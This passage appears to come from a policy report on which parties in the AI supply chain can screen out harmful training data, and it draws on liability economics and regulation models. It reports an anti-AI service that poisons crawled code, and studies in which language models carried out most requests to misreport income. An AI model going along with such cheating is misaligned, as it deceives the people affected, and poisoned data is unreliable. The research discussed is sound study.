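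The blurring tool also missed many faces. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition face detector on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where the curators' detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. The rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, about 109 million pictures in CommonPool show human faces that the tool doesn't blur. Most of those faces are tiny, though some are clear enough to recognise. The curators had tested Rekognition and found it more accurate, but Hong and colleagues suggest the curators may have chosen the free detector because Rekognition costs money.

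Even a better tool would leave a lot of work. The program that Hong and colleagues used to find names and account numbers also flagged random strings of digits, so people had to check its results. The researchers found about 14,000 more captions that mentioned résumés and could not check them all. Software can find known illegal images by matching them against a list, but someone has to look at a résumé to decide whether it belongs to a real person who would mind.

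The people affected can do little themselves. One person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. According to Hong and colleagues, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators were "not hosting any of these images". A website can delete its own copy, but the same picture often appears elsewhere. Hong and colleagues traced a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the owner's name, but CommonPool had taken the document from a different site.

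### What a trainer can find, and what it can no longer trace

A trainer can use hash lists to screen its data for child sexual abuse material. Amazon scanned the data it had gathered for its models in 2025, removed matches before training, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected images in their training data. Anthropic said it had searched its data but had reported none.

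Amazon's count is a poor measure of how much illegal material the data contained, because the company deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, which produced many false positives. The reports were also of little use to investigators, because Amazon did not say where it had found the files. It said it did not have that information because of the way it sourced the data. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that, according to NCMEC, the reports did not include the files or their hashes either. Other companies sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail for the police to follow up.

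A trainer that deletes such an image protects its own model. Removing the image from the web requires its address, which the crawler and the curator have. If they pass on files without addresses, the trainer can screen its own data but cannot help anyone upstream.

### Bad text

Illegal images are rare, but some kinds of unwanted text are common. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites earlier estimates that 2 to 6 percent of pages in Common Crawl contain hate speech and about 2 percent contain sexually explicit material. A small sample is enough to measure problems this common but is a poor way to find rare ones. A random sample of LAION-5B as large as the one Hong and colleagues used would have contained only about five of the 2,236 links.

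Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, sampled tokens from 11 open Chinese datasets and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. They found that pollution was widespread but uneven across the datasets, and that it kept changing on the Chinese web. A curator who tuned a filter in 2021 and never updated it may therefore miss much of the later pollution.

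Well-written falsehoods are even harder to screen for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examines the output of a service that opponents of AI built to feed crawlers bad data. Of the code sampled, 66.5 percent had defects such as invented facts or broken logic. A standard set of public filters passed 93.6 percent of the sampled code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code. The filters test whether code looks like code, and defective code usually does. The paper reports small amounts of the service's output already in Common Crawl. Catching such material would require running the code or checking the facts, which takes far more work than checking the format.

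A website owner's refusal, by contrast, is easiest to detect at the start, when a crawler visits the site. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 9.5 percent of the million most visited sites disallow Common Crawl's crawler, and it cites tests in which the crawler obeyed robots.txt. But a crawler can obey only the rules in place when it visits. More than 20 percent of the text that the educational dataset FineWeb-Edu took from pre-2024 crawls came from pages that their sites now block Common Crawl from visiting.

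A curator or trainer could check the current robots.txt files before using old pages. CommonPool's download tool ignores those files and checks only for a separate opt-out attached to each image, so an owner who wants to block the tool has to mark every image.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 percent of news outlets with a strong record of accuracy block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4 percent of outlets with a poor one. If crawlers obey these blocks, reliable news will make up a smaller share of the text they collect.

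### Filtering a subject out before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most careful experiment on filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models with harmless expert-written questions on related topics, as a stand-in for questions about the dangerous knowledge.

The first filter removed any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. This took very little compute, but it also removed many harmless documents. A second filter, a small classifier, could therefore check the removed documents and restore those it classified as harmless.

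O'Brien and colleagues used only the list in the main phase of training, where it removed 8.42 percent of the documents. In the short final phase, they tried the list with and without the classifier. The list alone removed 9.36 percent, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96 percent because the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Running it took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

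O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training worked slightly better there. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

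Fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even if the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired is harder, so filtering training data is especially useful to a trainer that publishes its model's weights and cannot watch what others do with them.

The filtered models could still answer the questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, so a deployer that connects such a model to a search engine restores much of the risk. The models were small and much weaker than commercial ones, and the test covered one subject. A trainer that used word lists for many subjects would lose far more of its data. By August 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained in detail what it removed or how well the filter worked.

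Filtering also seems to work worse for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic text before training. After safety training, those teams' models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory method, but needs no special facts to be rude. If this hypothesis is right, a curator can do much about dangerous knowledge but little about insults, which the trainer has to address by testing and adjusting the model.

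A curator could run such a filter once for all its users, but some of them will be biologists who may need the data it removes. LAION's solution was to publish two versions and let each trainer choose.

### What only the deployer can see

A deployer that knows its users can give some of them access to material it withholds from others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use biology out of its model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users.

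The deployer also sees what users send. Amazon's service for businesses that build on AI models automatically rejects and reports uploads that match known illegal images. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that scans of training data cannot give investigators the same detail as tools that consumers use.

Which law applies also depends on the deployer. Hong and colleagues examined which privacy rules would apply to the personal data in CommonPool. European law protects a résumé even if anyone can read it online, and it applies to firms of any size. California's law covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in yearly revenue, and exempts some public information. A university research team in the United States might therefore be free to use a file that a company in Berlin could not legally use. A curator that publishes the file for everyone can satisfy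 all these rules only by following the strictest.

All this assumes that the deployer and the user are different parties. Someone who runs an old copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer is both, so no one else screens their use of the model. For models with public weights, the trainer's checks are often the last dependable ones.

### Which stage can catch which harm

Nobody has compared the cost of screening at every stage, so the ratings below are rough. They describe what a party could do with existing tools, whether or not it does so today.

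| Harm | Crawler | Curator | Trainer | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known illegal images | Poorly | Cheaply | Cheaply, before training | Cheaply, in data it adds | Cheaply, in users' uploads |
| Illegal images on no list | Not at all | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Site owners' refusals | Cheaply | Cheaply, if it keeps addresses | Cheaply, if it has addresses | Poorly | Not at all |
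| Personal information | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Not at all | Cheaply | Cheaply, before training | Poorly | Poorly |
| Well-written falsehoods | Not at all | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly, better in a narrow field |
| Rude or hateful answers | Not at all | Poorly | Cheaply, by testing | Cheaply, by testing | Cheaply, by blocking |
| Harm that depends on the user or local law | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Poorly | Cheaply |

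Several parties can easily screen for known illegal images, and one check isn't enough, because the picture behind a link can change after the curator has checked it and hash lists grow every month. LAION's cleaned dataset reflects what its partners knew in July 2024, so a trainer who downloads the pictures today has to compare them with a current list.

To control access to dangerous knowledge, the trainer has to filter the data before training, and the deployer has to limit what a search tool returns and to whom.

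Personal information is the hardest case, because no party can screen for it well. A curator can drop the types of document that people rarely mean to publish, as Ai2 did with its PDFs, and a trainer can test whether the model repeats private details. A deployer can block answers that contain something like a card number, but it can't tell whether an address belongs to a shop or to someone in hiding. Each check misses a lot of personal information, so all three are needed.

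## Why parties that share the cost of a harm screen too little

Whether a party makes the checks it can depends largely on what it pays when a harmful item gets through. Long before AI chatbots, economists studying landfills, factories and computer networks worked out what happens when several parties split that payment. A small invented example shows how their results apply to an AI supply chain.

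Suppose a curator, a trainer and a deployer each get one chance to catch the same scan of someone's medical letter. A check costs the party that makes it 10 and catches the letter 80 percent of the time, whatever the others have done. If the letter gets past everyone and a chatbot repeats it to a stranger, the harm is 100. The table shows the total expected cost to everyone, including the patient.

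| Parties that screen | Cost of screening | Chance the letter gets through | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| Two | 20 | 4% | 4 | 24 |
| Three | 30 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 30.8 |

Two of the three parties should screen. A third check would minimize the harm, but it would cost 10 and prevent only 3.2 of harm. Shavell (2002) makes the same point about a single party in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. In his example, moderate care costs 3 and cuts the expected loss from 15 to 10. High care costs 3 more but cuts the loss by only another 2, so moderate care is best.

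### One party that pays for everything

In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A party that owes its victims nothing minimises *x* alone, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, the party pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses the socially best level.

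A negligence rule can lead to the same level of care. If the court sets the standard at the best level, the party meets it, because otherwise it would owe more in damages than it saved by taking less care. Under either rule, a single firm that did the work of the curator, the trainer and the deployer would check the letter twice.

### A third each

Now suppose that three separate firms do the work and each pays a third of any harm. If no other firm screens, a firm that does prevents expected harm of 80 and saves itself 26.7, well over the 10 it pays to screen. A second check would prevent another 16 of harm, but the firm making it would save only 5.3 and pay 10, so it doesn't screen. The total cost is therefore 30, when it would be 24 if two firms screened. Economists call the outcome with one screener a Nash equilibrium, which means that no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.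 The screener pays 16.7, and each of the two free-riders pays 6.7.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) finds a more extreme result in a model of computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if someone else could do it more cheaply, and the others do nothing. A deployer with a brand to protect may therefore do all the screening for its own product, even if the curator could have screened the dataset for less and covered every other product built on it.

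The equilibrium also leaves open which party screens. Each would prefer it to be one of the others, and in a supply chain each often can't see what the others have done. Suppose that each party therefore screens with some probability *p* and has to guess about the other two. It expects harm of 100(1 − 0.8*p*)² to get past them. Its own check would remove 80 percent of that, and it would save a third of what it removed. Screening and not screening cost it the same when

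(1/3) × 0.8 × 100 × (1 − 0.8*p*)² = 10,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.48. All three then screen about 11 percent of the time, wasting a check, and nobody screens about 14 percent of the time. The total cost averages 37.5, which is worse than having one reliable screener. No firm tosses a coin over this, but a party that can't find out whether its suppliers screen is in much the same position as one whose suppliers do toss coins.

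Adding parties makes this worse. In the next table, the costs and catch rate are the same, the parties split the harm equally, and each still screens at random.

| Parties sharing the harm | Chance that each one screens | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 6.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 48% | 23.0 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 26% | 39.7 | 50 |
| 6 | 7% | 70.8 | 75 |
| 8 | 0% | 100 | 100 |

Each extra party is another chance to catch the letter, yet it raises the total cost by 12.5. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly concluded that assigning more people to a task that any one of them could do can make an organisation less reliable, because they free-ride on one another.

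The example so far assumes that the three parties together pay for the whole harm. Often they don't, because a disclaimer works or because the patient never learns whom to sue. If each party expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, even the first check saves the party that runs it 8 and costs it 10, so nobody screens and the total cost is 100. If the others don't screen, a party will do so only if it bears more than an eighth of the harm.

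The example also assumes that the checks are independent, which is optimistic. If all three parties compare files with the same list of hashes, a second check of an unchanged file finds nothing the first one missed. Varian calls this the "best shot" case, in which only the greatest single effort counts. One check is then the right number, but parties that have to guess whether the others will screen do even worse than they did with independent checks. Each screens 39 percent of the time, nobody screens 23 percent of the time, and the total cost averages 50.

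### Why no division of the loss gets two parties to screen

A second check prevents harm of 16 and costs 10, so a party will add one only if it bears more than 10/16, or 62.5 percent, of the harm. Two parties will both screen only if each bears that much, which is impossible because their shares would total more than 100 percent. Putting most of the harm on one party doesn't solve the problem. If the deployer bears 70 percent, it will screen, but the curator and trainer, with 30 percent between them, will leave the screening to it. The deployer might pay one of them to add a second check, but that requires bargaining.

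Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members share their output and can observe the total but not one another's effort. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), fill in the steps of the proof. A member's effort is at its best level when a little more would raise the team's output by exactly what it costs that member. But members compare the cost of effort with their own pay, so they would all choose the best level only if each gained a full pound from every extra pound of output. That is impossible, because the team has only that one pound to divide among them.

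As Border points out, that argument covers only smooth ways of dividing the output. The full proof also rules out rules with a sudden jump, such as a heavy penalty for falling just short of a target. Suppose that output falls by one pound and nobody knows who slacked. To deter every member of a team of *n*, the rule has to cut each member's pay by at least what that member could have saved by slacking, which is about one pound. Total pay would then have to fall by about *n* pounds, but output has fallen by only one.

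In the medical letter example, the curator, trainer and deployer are in the same position as Holmström's team. From the leak alone, nobody can tell which of them skipped a check, or whether all three checked and missed the letter. Shares of 62.5 percent are enough in the example, rather than 100 percent, only because a check is an all-or-nothing choice that saves much more than it costs. If a check cost 15, both screeners would need to bear about 94 percent.

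Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the total. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if the team reaches the best output and nothing if it falls short, and the team throws the unpaid money away. In the example, the same idea would mean charging the curator and the trainer the full harm each. Each would then save 16 by checking, so both would check. In the 4 percent of cases where the letter still got through, they would together pay 200 for a harm of 100.

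The extra 100 has to go to somebody. Giving it to the victim is risky because, as Varian notes, a large enough payment may lead people to seek injury. The state could take it as a fine, but that would punish firms that had done everything right. Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that penalties of this kind do not generally bring out the best effort when members dislike risk. A small curator that could lose several years' revenue because a letter slipped past two careful checks would have good reason to leave the business.

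### Naming the parties that must screen

Holmström's result holds only when nobody can see who made an effort. If a court can find that out, there is a much better solution, which *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) explains using two firms that dump waste at one landfill. The damage from a leak grows faster than the amount of waste. Under strict liability each firm pays in proportion to what it dumped, so when one firm dumps more, the other pays part of the extra damage, and both dump too much. This happens whether or not the liability is joint and several, as long as both firms can pay.

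Negligence combined with joint and several liability changes this. If one firm keeps to the standard and the other dumps more than it allows, the second firm pays for all of the extra damage. That is more than it gains, so it complies. The firms can't both gain by breaking the standard either, because together they would owe more than they had gained, so at least one of them would do better by complying. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that the only equilibrium is for both to comply.

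Suppose the law in the example requires only the curator and the trainer to check. A party that skips its check must pay for the whole harm, unless both skip, in which case they split the cost. The curator's expected cost is then as follows.

| | Trainer checks | Trainer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Curator checks | 10 | 10 |
| Curator skips | 20 | 50 |

Checking is now cheaper for both the curator and the trainer, whatever the other does, so neither has to guess the other's choice. Both check, the deployer doesn't, and the total cost is 24. Each party faces the full harm when deciding whether to skip its check, even though the payments never exceed the harm on any one occasion.

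The whole-loss rule is essential. If a defaulter owed only half the loss, a curator who alone skipped the check would expect to pay 10, the same as the check costs. Kornhauser and Revesz find the same weakness in the landfill case when each firm at fault pays only for its own share of the damage.

Naming two parties also differs from putting the duty on the least-cost avoider. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that this idea assumes one party can prevent the accident alone, which no party in the example can do. If the law named only the curator, one check would take place and the total cost would be 30.

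The solution is demanding for courts. Under strict liability, Shavell notes, a court only has to observe the harm. Under negligence it also has to determine the best level of care and what the party actually did. For the medical letter, the court would need to know roughly how often a check succeeds and what it costs, and would need some record of whether the trainer ran one. A trainer can produce such a record far more easily than a patient can prove that there was no check.

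Liability also depends on victims suing, which they do only if the harm exceeds their own legal costs. Many small harms therefore never reach a court, even when the threat of a suit would have prevented far more harm than the suit cost. In the example, a curator that skips its check expects to pay 20 if every leak leads to a successful claim. If only four leaks in ten do, it expects to pay 8 and will skip the check. It will check only if more than half of the leaks would lead to a successful claim and it could afford to pay.

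Even when everyone complies, the patient bears harm of 4. Shavell shows that a negligence rule therefore lets people do too much of a risky activity, however carefully they do it. Suppose the scan is worth 22 to the three firms together as training material. Their two checks cost 20, so they keep it, although keeping it costs 24 once the patient's harm is included. Under strict liability, a single firm would have dropped it.

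### When one bad stage spoils the whole

In the case of the medical letter, any one party can prevent the harm, but some harms are prevented only if every party is careful. Dangerous biology information that a trainer has filtered out can come back through a fine-tuner's data or a deployer's search tool. Varian calls this the "weakest link" case, because the least careful party determines how reliable the system is.

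In a variant of the example, all three parties have to act to reduce the harm. If each spends 10, the expected harm falls from 100 to 20. If even one doesn't, the expected harm stays at 100 and the others have wasted their money. The total cost, including the expected harm, is 50 if everyone acts and 100 if nobody does.

Sharing the harm equally now works well. If the other two act, the third party saves 26.7 by joining them and pays 10. Each party needs to bear only an eighth of the harm to be willing to act, so the required shares total only three eighths. With *n* parties and equal shares, each is willing to act if 80/*n* is more than 10, which is also when the whole effort is worth its cost. In Varian's model, too, identical parties in a weakest-link system choose the best level of effort, however many there are.

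These parties need to trust each other to act. If the fine-tuner expects the deployer to do nothing, it gains nothing by acting, so nobody acting is also an equilibrium. A party bearing a third of the harm will act only if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that both others will act. Varian thinks it is natural to expect the parties to settle on the better outcome, where everyone acts, because they all prefer it. That is more plausible for two engineers in the same office than for a model's trainer and a stranger who downloads the weights.

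Real parties also differ in how much they stand to lose, and here the one with the least to lose determines the result. Varian shows that adding people with different costs makes a system more reliable when their efforts add up, but less reliable when it depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. A supply chain with eight links is more likely than one with three to include a hobbyist who bears no loss. If disclaimers leave one party with a tenth of the harm, it would pay 10 to save 8, so it doesn't act, and then the others don't either.

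A due-care rule helps parties trust each other, because each can predict what the others will probably do. Varian describes the legal standard as a focal point that can lead everyone to the best equilibrium. But the rule can also produce too much care. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter imagine two factories beside a lake, where contamination would do harm of 10 and a filter costs 6. If one filter is enough to prevent the harm, neither factory buys it, because each would rather pay half the harm, 5. If it takes two filters, they cost 12 together and aren't worth buying. Yet once one factory has a filter, the other will be liable for the full 10 unless it spends 6, so both may end up with filters.

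Courts can cause parties to take too much care, because they usually ask whether the defendant left out a precaution that was worth its cost, and they take what everyone else did as given. Suppose that preventing a harm of 80 requires the trainer, the fine-tuner and the deployer to spend 30 each. The total of 90 exceeds the harm, so none of them should act. But if the trainer and the fine-tuner have already acted, the deployer could prevent the whole harm by spending 30, and a court might well call it negligent for not doing so. Guttel and colleagues propose that a defendant should escape liability if its precaution became worthwhile only because others had taken too much care.

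### What people do when they can pass a choice on

All these calculations assume that a party cares only about money. People often behave better than that, and the question is how much of their good behaviour remains when someone else does the work.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people roll a die in private and earn one US cent for each spot they report. Anyone who cared only about money would report a six every time. The first study had 597 participants in four groups, and each person rolled ten times. In the group that reported its own rolls, about 95 percent were honest.

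The other groups delegated the reporting to a machine. Some participants wrote down which number the machine should report for each roll, and about 75 percent of them were honest. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and about 50 percent picked the honest set. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent set it to full accuracy. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

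The payoff was the same in all four groups, but the groups differed in how clearly participants had to spell out the cheating. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them cheat without seeing themselves that way.

This matters for the medical letter. Checking leaves the second screener only 4.7 worse off, because it pays 10 and saves 5.3. Someone who would feel bad enough about leaking a stranger's letter might check anyway. But few trainers have to write "keep the medical letters". They choose a dataset, or set a filter's threshold to get the amount of text they need, which is closer to turning a dial than to writing out a rule.

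In a later study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out. The writers asked for about as much cheating from a machine as from a person. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, many of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by obeying.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the study with a more realistic task, in which participants earned money and reported their income for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, while the language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Adding a ban on the specific kind of misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. When a model replaces people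 who sorted data, the supply chain loses some workers who might have objected.

People can also hand off a choice by picking an agent likely to make it the way they want. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) in which participants chose an agent to divide money on their behalf. They tended to choose the agents who gave least away, and donations fell. Similarly, a trainer that picks its supplier by price and volume could end up with the least careful curator without asking anyone to be careless.

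Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In the 2022 paper's experiment, a group had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and people behaved more cooperatively when they delegated to artificial agents. Jacob, Lambert and Peterle (2022), in *Several liability with sequential care*, tested a situation closer to a supply chain, in which two people share liability for one harm and choose their precautions in turn. The first spent much more on care than the economic model predicted, and the second tended to reciprocate when the model predicted free-riding. The calculations with the medical letter may therefore overstate free-riding, at least between two people who can see what the other has done.

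None of these studies observed a firm. The die-rollers could gain at most 60 cents and answered to nobody, whereas a company that trains a model may have millions at stake, as well as lawyers, a reputation and customers to keep. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social side, such as collusion or teamwork. Inside a firm, working with others could make cutting corners more or less likely. A team can talk its members out of it, or divide the decision so finely that nobody feels responsible, as some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed seem to have felt. Managers who must justify spending to a finance department may also weigh 5.3 against 10 more coldly than a volunteer with a die would.

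## What changes when the parties act in turn and bargain

The three firms in the medical letter example chose at the same moment and never paid one another. A company that builds on someone else's AI model receives it after the trainer has finished, can test it before adding safeguards of its own, and often pays for it. The trainer can predict how its customers will react to a safer or less safe model. Two recent studies include this order of events and these payments in their mathematics, and they reach different conclusions about whether a safety rule for downstream firms can make products less safe.

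### Two firms improving one product

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse a game between a *generalist*, which trains a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for one field such as health care, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality the firms can improve. The generalist raises it from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, so each further step costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the finished product earns revenue of *r*β₁. The generalist receives a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.

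Generalist's profit = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for each firm. Before anyone invests, a regulator can announce a minimum, or floor, for β₀, β₁ or both. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist. Each extra unit of safety brings the specialist (1 − δ)*r*, so it adds safety until the next unit would cost more than that. It therefore adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁, whatever level it inherits. The generalist can count on this fixed addition, and its best level is δ*r*/2*c*₀.

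In their worked example, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, so each makes a profit of 0.1875.

A single company that owned both firms would raise safety to 1, with half the increase at each stage, and would earn 0.5 in total instead of 0.375. The separate firms raise safety only half as far because, as Holmström explained, each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of what the effort earns.

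### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49 and asks nothing of the generalist. The two firms already reach 0.5 without the rule, but the rule changes what happens if the generalist does nothing. Without it, the specialist would add its usual 0.25 and stop. With it, the specialist must reach 0.49 or give up the product. Reaching 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. The generalist collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore does nothing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

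Laufer and colleagues call this *backfiring*. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares it to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks because the restaurants have to do the final one.

A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but the same formulas allow larger ones. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers final safety to that floor, a loss of about a quarter in the worst case. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would earn less by withdrawing than by continuing as before. The table applies the formulas to several rules, all with an equal split.

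| Floor | Generalist's level | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the generalist | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 on the generalist, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

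A high floor on the specialist alone does raise safety. With a floor of 1, the generalist has to do some of the work to keep the specialist from walking away. It does just enough for the specialist to break even and keeps the rest of the profit. The generalist therefore gains from all three specialist-only rules in the table, so a large trainer would have a commercial reason to favour rules that apply only to its customers.

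The specialist might not accept an equal split once it had to do all the work. The proof by Laufer and colleagues allows for this by letting the firms renegotiate after they hear of the floor and settle on the split with the highest joint profit. With a floor of 0.49, that split gives the generalist 87.75 percent of the revenue. The generalist then brings safety to 0.245 and earns 0.36995. The specialist breaks even, and the final safety level is still 0.49.

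That outcome is hard on the specialist because the rule is based only on joint profit, regardless of who receives it. Laufer and colleagues therefore also simulated two other bargaining rules, one that maximises the product of the two firms' profits and one that maximises the smaller profit. Some floors backfired under all three rules.

### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple game, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A floor is weak if it is at or below the safety level the firms would reach without regulation. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist takes a larger share. In the worked case, a generalist with 20 percent of the revenue withdraws only if the floor is above 0.45, while one with 80 percent withdraws at any floor above about 0.30.

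Laufer and colleagues later extended the proof to products that vary in both safety and performance. Backfiring still occurs if the two firms would have put some money into each quality without regulation. This holds when work on one quality makes the other cheaper to improve and, up to a limit, when it makes the other more expensive to improve. If the market rewarded only performance, safety would be zero without regulation, so no rule could lower it.

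In this game, a floor on the generalist alone never backfires, but floors on both firms can if the generalist's is too low. In the worked case, a floor of 0.49 on the specialist and 0.05 on the generalist still lets the generalist cut back to 0.05 and earn 0.2425. Raising the generalist's floor to 0.24 is enough to make cutting back unprofitable.

A regulator may set a floor that some firms already exceed, because one rule often covers products that differ a great deal. In an example with one generalist and three specialists in different fields, Laufer and colleagues imposed the same floor of 1.2 on all three specialists. Safety fell in two of the fields, and total safety across the three also fell. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the generalist removed the problem, and the least safe of the three products improved.

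### Rules that let firms rely on each other

In the table, both firms earn more under floors of 0.5 and 1 than without a rule, even though a rule can only remove options. The rule helps because, without it, neither firm could trust the other to do its part.

Suppose they agree informally that the generalist will go to 0.5 and the specialist to 1. Once the generalist has done its work, the specialist earns most by adding its usual 0.25 and stopping at 0.75. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than it would without the agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't go to 0.5. The floor on the specialist makes its promise believable, and the floor on the generalist stops that firm from using the specialist's duty as an excuse to withdraw. Economists call an arrangement like this a *commitment device*.

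Laufer and colleagues prove that a regulator can also raise both firms' profits by setting each floor slightly above the level the firm would have chosen. A firm that moves slightly beyond its own best level loses almost nothing, because at that point the extra cost just matches the extra revenue. It also receives a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra effort, at no cost to itself. In the worked case, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924. When the model includes performance as well as safety, the proof requires that the two qualities neither hinder nor help each other too strongly. If improving one makes the other much cheaper, the market may already give the firms enough reason to invest.

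Together, the two firms gain 0.125 from floors of 0.5 and 1, so they would be willing to pay up to that amount for regulation. Laufer and colleagues suggest this might explain why some firms publicly ask for it. A firm might also ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals, but the game has only one generalist, so it can't be used to distinguish these motives.

If a regulator can measure β₀ and β₁, perhaps the firms can too, and they could write the levels into a contract instead of relying on regulatory floors. Laufer and colleagues accept much of this, treating floors as equivalent to a more detailed contract. They say one reading of their result is that a plain revenue share is a poor contract for this situation. But only firms that negotiate can agree on a detailed contract, which leaves out anyone on standard terms or using a free download.

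### Several firms that pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from a similar situation but finds no backfiring. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version, only the agency is penalized for such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation.

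The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Both kinds of training reduce accidents, and each additional example helps less than the one before. An agency's own examples are more useful to it than the provider's because they come from its line of business.

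An agency with total safety *N* has costs per sale of *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b*/*N*^β is the cost of remaining accidents. This β measures how quickly training helps and is unrelated to the safety levels β₀ and β₁ above. Total safety is *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the number of the agency's own examples and *n* is the number of the provider's. The power ρ is below 1, so the provider's examples count for less.

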